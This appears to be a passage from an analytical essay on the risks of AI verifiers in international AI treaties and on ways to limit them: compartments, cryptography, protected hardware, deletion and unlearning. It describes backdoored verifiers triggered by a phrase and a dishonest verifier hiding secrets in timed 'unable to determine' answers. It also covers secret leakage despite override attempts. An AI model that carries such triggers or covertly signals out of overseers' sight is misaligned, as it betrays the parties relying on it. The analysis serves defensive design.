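A more successful operation involved Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold governments cipher machines to protect their diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the firm in 1970. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

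The owners had the machines use ciphers that the owners themselves could break. The machines still scrambled messages and protected them against most other eavesdroppers, so ordinary users had no sign that anything was wrong. More than 120 countries bought them, including both India and Pakistan, so Washington could read the messages of two enemies that could not read each other's.

This is close to the pool of secrets that an AI verifier would hold, and the owners sometimes used it to help one side. During the Falklands War in 1982, the United States passed information from Argentine messages to Britain. It also had this advantage as a go-between in 1978, when American intelligence read the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo while President Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David. The talks succeeded, but it is unclear whether the intercepts changed any American proposal.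 Carter had other influence, including the aid that both countries wanted.

The firm's Swiss address helped it win customers because buyers thought of Switzerland as neutral. The Soviet Union and China suspected its Western connections and never bought its machines. Iran also had doubts, and in 1992 it arrested one of the firm's salesmen, Hans Bühler. It held him for about nine months, but he could not have revealed the arrangement because he did not know about it. A party that questioned the staff of a compromised AI verifier might likewise meet people who sincerely believed it was secure.

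### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has long accused the IAEA of the same kind of betrayal. After a bomb killed a scientist from its Natanz enrichment plant in January 2012, Iranian officials said he had recently met inspectors. That September the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, suggested saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He said explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant in August and inspectors had asked for a surprise visit the next morning. In June 2025 Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents, and alleged that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists who were later killed.

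The agency has rejected such accusations, and Iran has published nothing outsiders could use to confirm them. Israel also had other ways to learn the names. In 2018 its agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse, and its spies have worked in Iran for decades. A leak is still possible, but a killing or an air strike is poor evidence of one.

The best-documented breach was by an inspected state against its inspectors. In 2025 the IAEA said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents some years earlier. A state that knows what its inspectors know can prepare its answers accordingly. Inspectors of chemical weapons have also been targeted. In April 2018, Dutch officials caught Russian military intelligence officers with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network, in a car parked beside its headquarters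 in The Hague.

Iran acted on its suspicions after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Its parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA until the safety of its facilities and scientists was guaranteed, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. Some later returned to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power plant. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the arrangement after the UN restored sanctions and, in November, the IAEA's Board demanded more information.

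The inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment plants when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The agency therefore could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade, which it had tracked closely before the first war. The attacks explain much of Iran's refusal to let inspectors back in, because it had obvious reasons not to reveal what had survived. But the belief that inspectors' data had helped the attackers choose targets gave Iran another reason to keep them out, whether or not the belief was true.

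### Who could read or steer an AI verifier

The developer of an AI verifier would have more control over it than Washington had over UNSCOM. The developer could record the data the verifier reads, as the hidden antennas recorded Iraqi messages, and could also change its conclusions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer could in principle train a verifier to overlook a violation whenever a file contained a particular phrase, and tests without the phrase would not reveal the flaw.

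The state that hosted the verifier's computers would have physical access to them and could order the operator to cooperate in secret. A neutral host would reduce this risk, but buyers of Crypto AG's machines relied on Swiss neutrality and were still spied on. An intruder could copy the data or the verifier itself without anyone's cooperation.

Insiders exposed the earlier cases. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, described the commission's work with the CIA, and the journalists who uncovered Crypto AG's ownership relied on the intelligence services' internal histories. An AI verifier would need far fewer staff, so fewer people could expose a controller that misused it.

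The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to limit AI training acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. It supports separate efforts by the United States and China to check compliance, so neither has to rely on a single inspector. This protects each country from a verifier that the other's engineers have corrupted, but it also brings back the mutual inspection that an AI verifier was supposed to replace.

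### A court ruling on a developer's control

A recent American case depended on how much control a developer keeps after delivering a model. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department excluded Claude from its supply chain as a security risk. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

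The department relied partly on Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department also cited a dispute over whether the company's terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The court answered that the department cannot use AI systems that are never updated, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version.

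The parties to a treaty would face the same problem. They could freeze a version of the verifier that both had tested, but cheaters would keep finding better ways to hide what they do. If they accepted updates, they would have to trust the developer again each time.

The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition does not require a bad motive, writing that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, had similarly argued that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as covering only subversive and deceptive acts,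 not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

The ruling concerned the risk that Claude might refuse a task. It did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or leaked any data. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. Still, if a government can treat a domestic company as a risk because its AI might refuse a task, a rival government would have more reason to distrust a verifier that the company built.

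The case also shows how a government could pressure a developer. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A government that could threaten a developer's business might not need to break into the verifier to influence it.

The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed several earlier rulings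 that favoured the executive. In August a federal court in California set aside a separate designation of Anthropic, made under a law that defines the risk more narrowly.

### Power for the verifier and power for its controller

There is little historical evidence that knowing states' secrets makes an inspector powerful. The IAEA and the OPCW had no armies and depended on their members, who funded them and could vote out their leaders, so they could have done little with a secret except publish it. An AI verifier would have the same weaknesses if the parties kept control of its funding, hardware and mandate. But it would also know far more than either agency did, and we cannot tell from their records whether that would make up for the weaknesses.

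The evidence about controllers is stronger. Through UNSCOM and Crypto AG, a state that already had armed forces and diplomats obtained secrets it could act on at once. Both cases are better evidence of an information advantage than of leverage, since American eavesdropping did not make Saddam comply and may have made him more obstinate. But a verifier's controller could use the secrets for air strikes, sanctions or trade talks without making a threat that anyone could trace to the verifier. The more urgent danger for A or B is therefore that the other state, or the developer's home government, is reading what their trusted verifier sees or steering what it does.

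## Dividing the information among separate compartments

If no single system held both states' secrets, there would be no combined pool for a verifier to exploit or for its controller to read. Designers could try to achieve this with compartments, parts of a system that each hold some of the secrets and cannot read the rest.

A party's secrets can leak to the other party, for example through a careless report, or to outsiders such as the developer, the host or a thief. They also reach the verifier itself whenever it does its job. Engineers have designed most privacy technology to prevent leaks to other parties and outsiders, but only limiting what the verifier itself learns removes its information advantage. A verifier that leaked nothing would still know about A's chip shortage and B's undeclared computing centre, and could still choose what to report.

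### Three ways to divide the work

| Division | What one compartment reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **By party** | All of A's records, or all of B's | A mismatch between the two states' records |
| **By question** | Both states' chip counts, or both states' electricity use | A mismatch between a state's chips and its electricity use |
| **By stage of work** | The raw records, or only the conclusions drawn from them | A mistake made at another stage |

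Dividing the information by party resembles traditional arms control, in which Chennery and colleagues found that rivals nearly always inspected each other directly. Dividing it by question leaves several smaller pools of information. The compartment for counting chips, for example, would still contain both the fact that A is short of them and the number B has.

Dividing the work by stage mainly makes tampering harder, because whoever collects the evidence cannot also write the verdict. The compartment that analyses the raw records still sees everything. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) warns that separate roles limit one operator's control only if their governance is genuinely independent, and that a detailed store of evidence can become a surveillance system.

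The best-known rule for dividing by party is the "Chinese wall", which David Brewer and Michael Nash formalised in 1989 for consultants who advise competing companies. The rule puts competitors in the same conflict class. A consultant may start with any company's files, but once she has opened one bank's files, she may not open a rival bank's. She may still open an oil company's files, because oil companies are in a different class.

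A second rule restricts writing, because otherwise a consultant could write the first bank's secret into the oil company's files, where a colleague who works for the rival bank might read it. For a verifier, A and B would be in the same class, so a copy of the AI that had opened A's files could never open B's files or leave notes where a copy working on B could find them.

This rule forbids the comparison that revealed the 15,000 smuggled chips. Two compartments that each read one state's records would both have reported no problem. Finding the smuggling requires either seeing both numbers or computing with them without seeing them.

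The simplest solution is a short program that receives one total from each compartment and can only subtract one from the other. It would hold two numbers instead of two archives, but somebody must decide in advance which numbers to compare.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, because its owner will not let them learn the design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the object's radiation and shows only a green or red light. The device still records secret measurements, so the owner has to trust that it has no hidden transmitter, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged it to show green.

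In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method of verifying nuclear warheads with equipment that never records the secret. The equipment compares an object with a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from deployed missiles.

1. The owner secretly preloads two identical sets of neutron detectors. At a point where a genuine warhead would let 1,200 neutrons through, the owner preloads 3,800 counts, so that the total will be 5,000. The owner does the same at every other point.
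2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object.
3. The two sides shine neutrons through both and read the totals.

If the object is genuine, every detector reads about 5,000. The inspector knew that number in advance, so the reading reveals only that the objects match. The preloaded counts also vary randomly, in a way that makes the small fluctuations in the totals uninformative.

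Suppose the object is a fake that lets 2,000 neutrons through at that point, so its detector reads 5,800. The owner could try to hide this by preloading only 3,000 counts in one set, but if the inspector puts that set behind the reference warhead, the detector reads 4,200. The owner has a one in two chance of escaping detection in one round, and about one in a thousand over ten.

This method prevents leaks to the other party and to outsiders. It also leaves no verifier that knows the design, because nothing on the inspector's side ever contains it. But it can only test whether two objects match, so it cannot detect a warhead hidden in another building.

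### Computing with records that nobody sees together

Zero-knowledge proofs do something similar for data. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describe a system in which each state keeps its own inventory of warheads and gives its rival a cryptographic commitment to each record, a short string that fixes the record's contents without revealing them. When a warhead moves, its owner sends a new commitment and a proof that the move obeyed the treaty. The rival can later demand to see selected records and use the commitments to check whether the owner has altered them.

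The system also addresses each side's distrust of the other's cryptography. It combines an American and a Russian method of producing the strings, so it stays secure as long as either method does. Its research team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

Such a proof is only as reliable as the records it uses. Perry and Zhukov argue that states have strong reasons to keep their inventories accurate, because a false database could make them lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice inconsistencies. The smuggling example is less reassuring, because a proof based on B's falsified import records would still have been mathematically valid.

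To find the forgery, the states could compare their totals using secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from private inputs without revealing them. Each state splits its number into two random-looking parts and sends one part to the other state's computer. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000,003, a prime number, as a clock wraps around at 12.

| | Part on A's computer | Part on B's computer | Sum after wrapping |
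|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips A licensed** | 612,345 | 427,658 | 40,000 |
| **Chips B holds** | 250,000 | 805,003 | 55,000 |
| **Held minus licensed** | 637,658 | 377,345 | 15,000 |

B's part on A's computer is a random number, so A learns nothing from it, and B likewise learns nothing from A's part. Each computer subtracts the parts it holds, and the states add the results only after that.

The answer of 15,000 would still reveal B's stock, because A could add it to 40,000. The states could reveal less by having the computers multiply the hidden difference by a random number that neither knows. The result is then 0 if the figures match and a meaningless number if they don't. But cryptography cannot hide what the answer itself reveals about the inputs. If A already knows that B holds either 40,000 or 55,000 chips, A can work out which it is even from this answer.

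With multi-party computation, no verifier sees both numbers, so none has an information advantage on this question. But the parties must write the question down exactly before they start, and complicated questions take a lot of computing resources.

Cryptographers have started extending these methods to AI. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that a particular model produced an output, that each step of a training process used the agreed data, or that training had a certain property. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers training substantially harder to prove than a model's outputs, because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites researcher Yonadav Shavit's earlier judgement that zero-knowledge proofs are computationally inefficient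 at this scale. Shavit instead suggested a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

Some checks also depend on facts outside the computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI-designed drug, whose properties a buyer can confirm only with a laboratory test. It cites earlier work that found limits on how quickly anyone can check such claims, even when privacy doesn't matter. Checking compliance with a limit on training runs poses the same difficulty when it relies on power meters or counts of physical chips.

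### Protected hardware and the AI inside it

Confidential computing is much faster than these cryptographic methods because the program runs on ordinary data inside a protected chip. Typically, the chip encrypts the program's memory, then computes and signs a fingerprint of the program. A and B check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on before sending their data, which they encrypt so that only this program can decrypt it. The program releases only its answer.

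The demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic relied on this family of technologies. It kept each side's data hidden from the other, which Harack calls mutual privacy. Inspectors need this protection too, because a test for dangerous biological knowledge may contain such knowledge, and a developer that saw the test in advance could train a model to pass it. Harack thinks AI companies and oversight bodies could use the approach at scale today to protect commercial secrets.

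State secrets need stronger protection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) share Harack's doubts about existing chips and call computing infrastructure that both rivals trust "a tall order".

Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how it would work.

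1. While a state's own data centre runs its computations, special equipment produces commitments to the data and code.
2. The state later brings the data and code to the neutral centre, where the commitments show whether they are the originals.
3. The other state supplies its secret tests, and the centre runs them.
4. Only the results leave the building.

The commitments could come from features already in some AI chips or from new equipment on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops the network version, in which devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would compute a fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint.

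Each side could also avoid trusting the other's chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. Its security would depend on physical monitoring and on repeating calculations and comparing the results. The overview treats zero-knowledge proofs as a later replacement if they become practical.

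All these designs hide data from the people who run the machines, but not from the program inside, which has to decrypt the data to use it. This hardly matters if the program only multiplies chips by hours and compares the result with a limit. But *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an open-source language model in protected hardware, and that model would read whatever the parties submit. If the neutral data centre housed an AI verifier with access to both states' files, the secrets would be harder for outsiders to steal, but the verifier's information advantage would be no smaller.

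The AI might not know whether it is running inside protected hardware. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, study AI agents that negotiate over an invention in an environment that deletes everything if they reach no deal. The agents cannot observe that environment directly and have to rely on evidence given to them as text. A verifier with the same limitation might discuss A's secrets in a fake environment that B had built.

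### Inspecting a model "down to the byte"

Harack's argument that all parties can inspect code "down to the byte" works well for a program that adds up chip-hours, because engineers from both states could read all of it and agree on what it does.

The same inspection of a trained model would show only that nobody had changed the weights, not how the model would behave. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) explains that the usual software auditing methods depend on explicit logic. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that trained experts check against objective standards in nuclear inspections.

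A zero-knowledge proof could show that the agreed model produced a verdict from the agreed data. The proof would still be valid if the model skewed its estimates or overlooked a violation. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system that both sides trusted could check complex properties without revealing secrets, but they say this depends on the technology developing favourably.

The designers could tell a single model to keep A's and B's secrets apart, but experiments suggest that such instructions are a poor substitute for real compartments. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave language models a secret and asked them to write a short story about something else. A guesser that read the story and chose between two possible secrets was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. In two families of models, small versions showed no leakage, but the guesser's accuracy reached 83–84% among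 versions with at least 12 billion parameters.

Models may also leak secrets that they refuse to state. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, including orders to ignore their earlier instructions. Decoding programs could still recover information about the number from the models' other outputs.

Testers can prove that a model leaks by finding one question that makes it leak, but proving that a model doesn't leak is much harder. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) points out that a certificate has to show that leakage is limited for every question the model might receive, and that a search covering only some questions can miss the ones that cause leaks. Allowing the verifier only a few fixed answers would prevent leaks through style and word choice, but the answers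 themselves would still carry information.

### How much a year of yes-or-no answers can reveal

Suppose a verifier answers one yes-or-no question a day about each of 100 sites. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so a year of answers can carry up to 36,500 bits, enough for about 4,500 characters of text. Honest answers would carry less, because most would be predictable. If a random 1% of the answers were "no", the total would be about 2,900 bits.

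A dishonest verifier would need only a little of this capacity. Suppose it can also answer "unable to determine" and does so once in the year. It could give that answer for any of 100 sites on any of 365 days, which makes 36,500 possibilities. An accomplice in B's government who knew the code could learn from the site and date exactly how many chips A was missing, up to 36,500, while to A the answer would look like one faulty sensor.

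The party asking the questions can also extract secrets. Harack and colleagues consider a check in which one state declares the layout of its electricity grid and the other supplies its own estimates for comparison. The second state could choose its estimates so that the answers revealed something else it wanted to know. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify one square on a map divided into a million squares. The first state might also learn how much its rival's satellites had seen.

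Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a way to measure such losses. A system satisfies it at level ε if changing one record never makes any output more than e^ε times as likely. A small ε means an observer learns little about any single record. The losses add up, so k releases at level ε together guarantee only level kε.

With ε = 0.1, changing one record can make a given day's answer at most about 1.1 times as likely. After 365 daily answers about that record, the total ε is 36.5, and the full set of answers can become about 7 quadrillion times as likely, which is no protection. A more careful calculation, which accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails, reduces the total to about 14, but that still allows a factor of about a million.

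Differential privacy also works by adding noise, which is a serious drawback for a verifier. At ε = 0.1, a yes-or-no answer about a single site could be right at most 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The method suits statistics about many people, where one person's data has little effect on the result, but a treaty verifier has to report on a particular site, and the noise would hide what it found there.

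The verifier could reveal less by giving one answer a month for all 100 sites together. This would lower the limit from 36,500 bits a year to 12, but A might then learn of a forbidden training run too late to stop it. If the verifier also explained its answers, it would disclose more. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) found that even accurate transcripts of AI debates can gradually disclose substantial hidden information. It recommends checking the total disclosed, including what a debate reveals by stopping early.

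Daley argues for a broader requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should keep the answer about compliance separate from everything else it collects, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Its designers should also test what somebody could learn by asking repeated questions or combining the answers with other data.

He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he cautions that this does not show that filtering would work for a whole treaty system facing a hostile state. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes one component, letting the owner of the data inspect every disclosure an AI service makes. In a treaty, this would let A check that reports to B contained nothing about A's missing chips. It would not help against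 the coded "unable to determine", because A would see the answer without recognising the code.

Filterability therefore mainly addresses leaks to the other party and to outsiders. A could learn from a complete record of what the verifier collected how much information the verifier had, but the record would not reduce that amount.

### Compartments that use copies of one model

The cheapest option would be to run a copy of the same AI model in each compartment, but the copies' errors may not be independent. Two compartments that each miss a violation 10% of the time would both miss it only 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but could both miss it 10% of the time if they were copies with the same blind spot.

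Copies may also influence each other in ways that outsiders cannot see. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a model that was fond of owls produced lists of numbers that seemed unrelated to owls. When the researchers trained a copy of the same original model on those numbers, the copy became fonder of owls. The effect largely disappeared when the second model came from a different original model.

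That experiment suggests that people checking the messages between compartments could miss something that affects a related model. But it involved training, so it does not show that one copy could pass A's secrets to another just by sending it a report. The danger would be greatest if the operator regularly retrained the copies on one another's work.

Copies could also share a bias without exchanging messages. For example, two verifiers might both favour peace. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, but developers often train on similar data, so some shared bias could remain.

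### What division costs in detection

Dividing the information weakens detection more for some kinds of cheating than for others. B's undeclared computing centre appears in B's own records, so a compartment with access to only those records could find it. The verifier would no longer know that B would pull ahead of A if the agreement collapsed, but it doesn't need to know that to judge compliance. In this case, division removes much of the verifier's advantage without weakening detection.

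Dividing the information also loses little when the negotiators know which records to compare. In the smuggling example, 15,000 of B's 55,000 chips have no licence. If the states compared the serial numbers of just ten randomly chosen chips with A's export list, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one unlicensed chip, and nobody would need to see the other 54,990 numbers. If only 1% of the chips were unlicensed, the states would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. This works only if B lets the states draw the sample from its whole stock, including any chips it has hidden.

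The main difficulty with separate compartments is that the negotiators must anticipate which comparisons will be needed. Suppose a laboratory in B runs 60% of the permitted computation on its own chips and another 60% on machines it secretly rents from a company in A. Each set of logs is under the limit, but the two parts together make one forbidden training run. An AI that read both sets of logs might notice the same unusual file names in each. Separate compartments would miss the connection unless the negotiators had included that comparison.

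A cheating state that knew how the compartments worked would choose a method of this kind, so an average detection rate would be misleading. If the compartments caught 90% of ordinary violations and none of the split runs, B would split its runs, and the chance of catching it would be close to zero. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, division could reduce τ below the minimum that makes an agreement worthwhile.

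A compartment that sees less must also take more on trust. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) examines this problem for software that approves actions by AI agents. A server that never receives the raw data cannot compute facts about it, so it has to rely on what the data's owner reports. The paper's rule is that the system should accept a fact only from a party that could not lie about it undetected. Under that rule, the verifier could not rely on B's own report of how much computation its laboratories had used, and would need the logs or independent measurements.

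Collecting different kinds of evidence would recover some of what is lost by dividing the information. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including chip features, network devices, power sensors and whistleblowers, and argue that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. Each compartment could handle one layer and reach its own verdict. But Baker and colleagues also expect that states could circumvent the layers based on chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

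The parties could also let the compartments do the routine work and pool the data only when a compartment finds something suspicious. A fresh copy of the verifier would then read the relevant files from both states, answer one question and shut down. Pooling would be rare and temporary, although a state could raise false suspicions to trigger it. The copy would still have the full information advantage while it was running, and the parties would have to be sure that nothing it learned was kept after it shut down.

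## Deleting the data after each inspection

Compartments limit what a verifier learns during an inspection. The parties could also have the verifier delete everything it learned once it has reported, as Forethought's auditor does. If deletion worked, the verifier would start every inspection knowing nothing about either state.

### Where a secret can persist

Suppose the verifier has read A's records and found the chip shortage. By the time it reports, that fact may exist in several places.

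| Where the secret is | Can the operator erase it? | Could a party confirm that? |
|---|---|---|
| **Submitted files and backups** | Yes, by encrypting them on arrival and later destroying the key | No, because somebody may have copied them first |
| **Working memory and logs** | Yes, if the program saves nothing outside its own session | Partly, with protected hardware |
| **Model weights, if the operator trained the model on the files** | Yes, by returning to a copy saved before the training | Partly, by checking the saved copy's fingerprint |
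| **The verifier's notes and conclusions** | Only if the system tracks what each one drew on | Partly, with protected hardware |
| **Reports that others have read** | No | There is nothing to confirm |

The verifier's notes are easy to overlook when deleting inspection data. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) study AI assistants that summarize what users tell them and reuse those summaries later. In their example, Alice tells an assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant copies the code into a summary of the day, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile of her. Deleting Alice's message leaves the code in the summary and the profile.

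The researchers planted secrets in test conversations and deleted the messages that contained them. They then tried to recover the secrets as a thief who had stolen every stored file and the current keys. After ordinary deletion, they recovered 70 of 71 secrets. When they gave each item its own key and destroyed the key to the deleted message, they still recovered 67.

With the researchers' own system, Linera, the thief recovered none. Linera computes the key for each summary from the keys of everything the model had in view when it wrote the summary. Destroying one message's key therefore makes every later text that might depend on that message unreadable, wherever the copies are. The drawback is that a lot of harmless material becomes unreadable too. If the system forgets a random share p of all messages, a summary written from f messages survives with probability

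(1 − p)^f

If 1% of the messages are deleted and each summary draws on 130 messages, only 27% of the summaries survive. In the experiment, deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 73% of what the model had written, but only 3.8% when the model wrote from four messages at a time. A verifier's most useful notes would compare many of A's records with many of B's, so deleting A's data in this way would also delete much of what the verifier had concluded about B.

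Ameur and colleagues list three things that no storage system can remove: what the model's weights already contain, anything somebody copied before the deletion, and facts that other sources repeat. For example, A's chip shortage might also show up in the chip maker's delivery records.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

A party can't confirm deletion by watching the operator erase a file, because the operator may have another copy. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) point out that a copy of digital data is as good as the original, so no one can prove that they have deleted ordinary data. Researchers have found ways to prove deletion, but only under special conditions.

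One way to prove that a device has deleted its data is to leave it no room for a copy. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, fill a small device's whole memory with random data and then ask for the data back. A device that had kept 20 bits of its old contents would have to guess 20 bits of the random data, and would succeed about once in a million attempts. The proof assumes that the memory has a known size, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test.

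Those assumptions might hold for a simple sensor at a factory gate, but they are much harder to guarantee for a data centre. Filling 10 petabytes of storage with random data over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about nine days, and an operator who had secretly copied the files to an extra disk would still pass.

Quantum physics allows a stronger proof because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender stores random bits in quantum particles, choosing one of two encodings for each. Measuring a particle in the wrong encoding gives a random answer and destroys the bit. The sender uses the bits in the first encoding to scramble the message and those in the second as a check.

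To delete the message, the receiver measures every particle in the second encoding and returns the results, which the sender compares with the check bits. These measurements destroy the bits needed to unscramble the message, so the receiver cannot read it even after getting the key. If the receiver instead measured everything in the first encoding to keep the message readable, it would have to guess the check bits. With 20 check bits, it would pass about once in a million attempts.

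The guarantee holds only if the receiver gets the key after deleting the message. Anyone who had the key and the particles together could read the message and still produce a valid proof of deletion. The scheme could therefore protect records that B deposits in case of a later dispute and nobody ever opens, but not records the verifier has read. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes work by Bartusek and Khurana extending the idea to encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it. Running a large AI model on encrypted data would take vastly more computing power than running it normally.

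Confidential computing is more practical. A protected chip can sign a statement that it has just started the agreed program, with the agreed model weights and no data from earlier sessions. If the parties have checked that the program writes nothing outside protected memory, they have good evidence that each inspection starts afresh. They then have to trust the chip and its maker instead of the operator.

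### AI agents that forget an invention

A verifier that reliably forgets what it inspects could make some deals possible that people cannot make among themselves. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow described a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. Buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have got it for nothing. An inventor who expects this may tell investors very little, and the invention may never get funding.

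*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution in which the inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into protected hardware. The name combines NDA (non-disclosure agreement) with AI.

1. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget.
2. The inventor's agent shows the other agent the invention.
3. The two agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the hardware deletes the whole session.

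Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. Without the hardware, the inventor keeps quiet and gets 40. With the hardware, the agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30.

Stephenson and colleagues prefer this approach to cryptographic proofs about selected features, because a buyer may not know what to ask. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift receives proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds, then discovers it is an elephant. Separate compartments have the same weakness.

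The hardware can protect only secrets that are not worth the risk of stealing. Suppose that k hardware providers would have to collude to steal a secret, and that they would share its value equally. The chance of detecting each provider's breach is p, and if anyone detects the theft, each provider loses C. Stealing does not pay if the secret is worth no more than

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

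With p at 0.5 and C at $1 billion, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $1 billion. If three providers would have to collude, the limit rises to $21 billion. But the formula assumes that providers can be punished. If a government ordered its own chip makers to collude, it could protect them from any penalty, and the limit would fall towards zero.

The agents also have to recognise when they are safe. Bottazzi and Park had ten language models play the inventor and varied what they told the models about the hardware. An AI judge scored how much of the invention each model revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

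| What the model learned about its surroundings | Average score |
|---|---|
| No protected hardware | 0.30 |
| A statement that the hardware was protected | 0.45 |
| The statement and a successful security check | 0.47 |
| The statement and a failed security check | 0.09 |

On average, an unsupported statement increased the models' disclosure almost as much as a statement backed by a check. But the models differed widely, with seven revealing more after the successful check and three revealing less. The protected hardware and the check were both fictitious, so some models disclosed more because of false evidence.

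### Removing facts from a trained model

If the operator has trained the verifier on the parties' files, it also has to remove their information from the model's weights. The surest method is to restore a copy saved before that training, but this also discards everything useful the model learned from the files. Researchers have looked for more selective methods, known as unlearning, that remove particular information from a trained model.

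Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 rather than 1949. An unlearning method has removed this fact only if the resulting weights would be no different, apart from chance, had the right answer been 1949. Let Y be the right answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The condition is

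I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

To test this, Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on four-fifths of the set, and asked about the rest. Because the facts were unrelated, the retraining could not teach the models the remaining ones. Yet it restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from the models' initial training, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden those facts instead of removing them. Unlearning seemed more robust for facts that a model had learned in a short additional round of training, which is probably how a verifier would learn from A's files.

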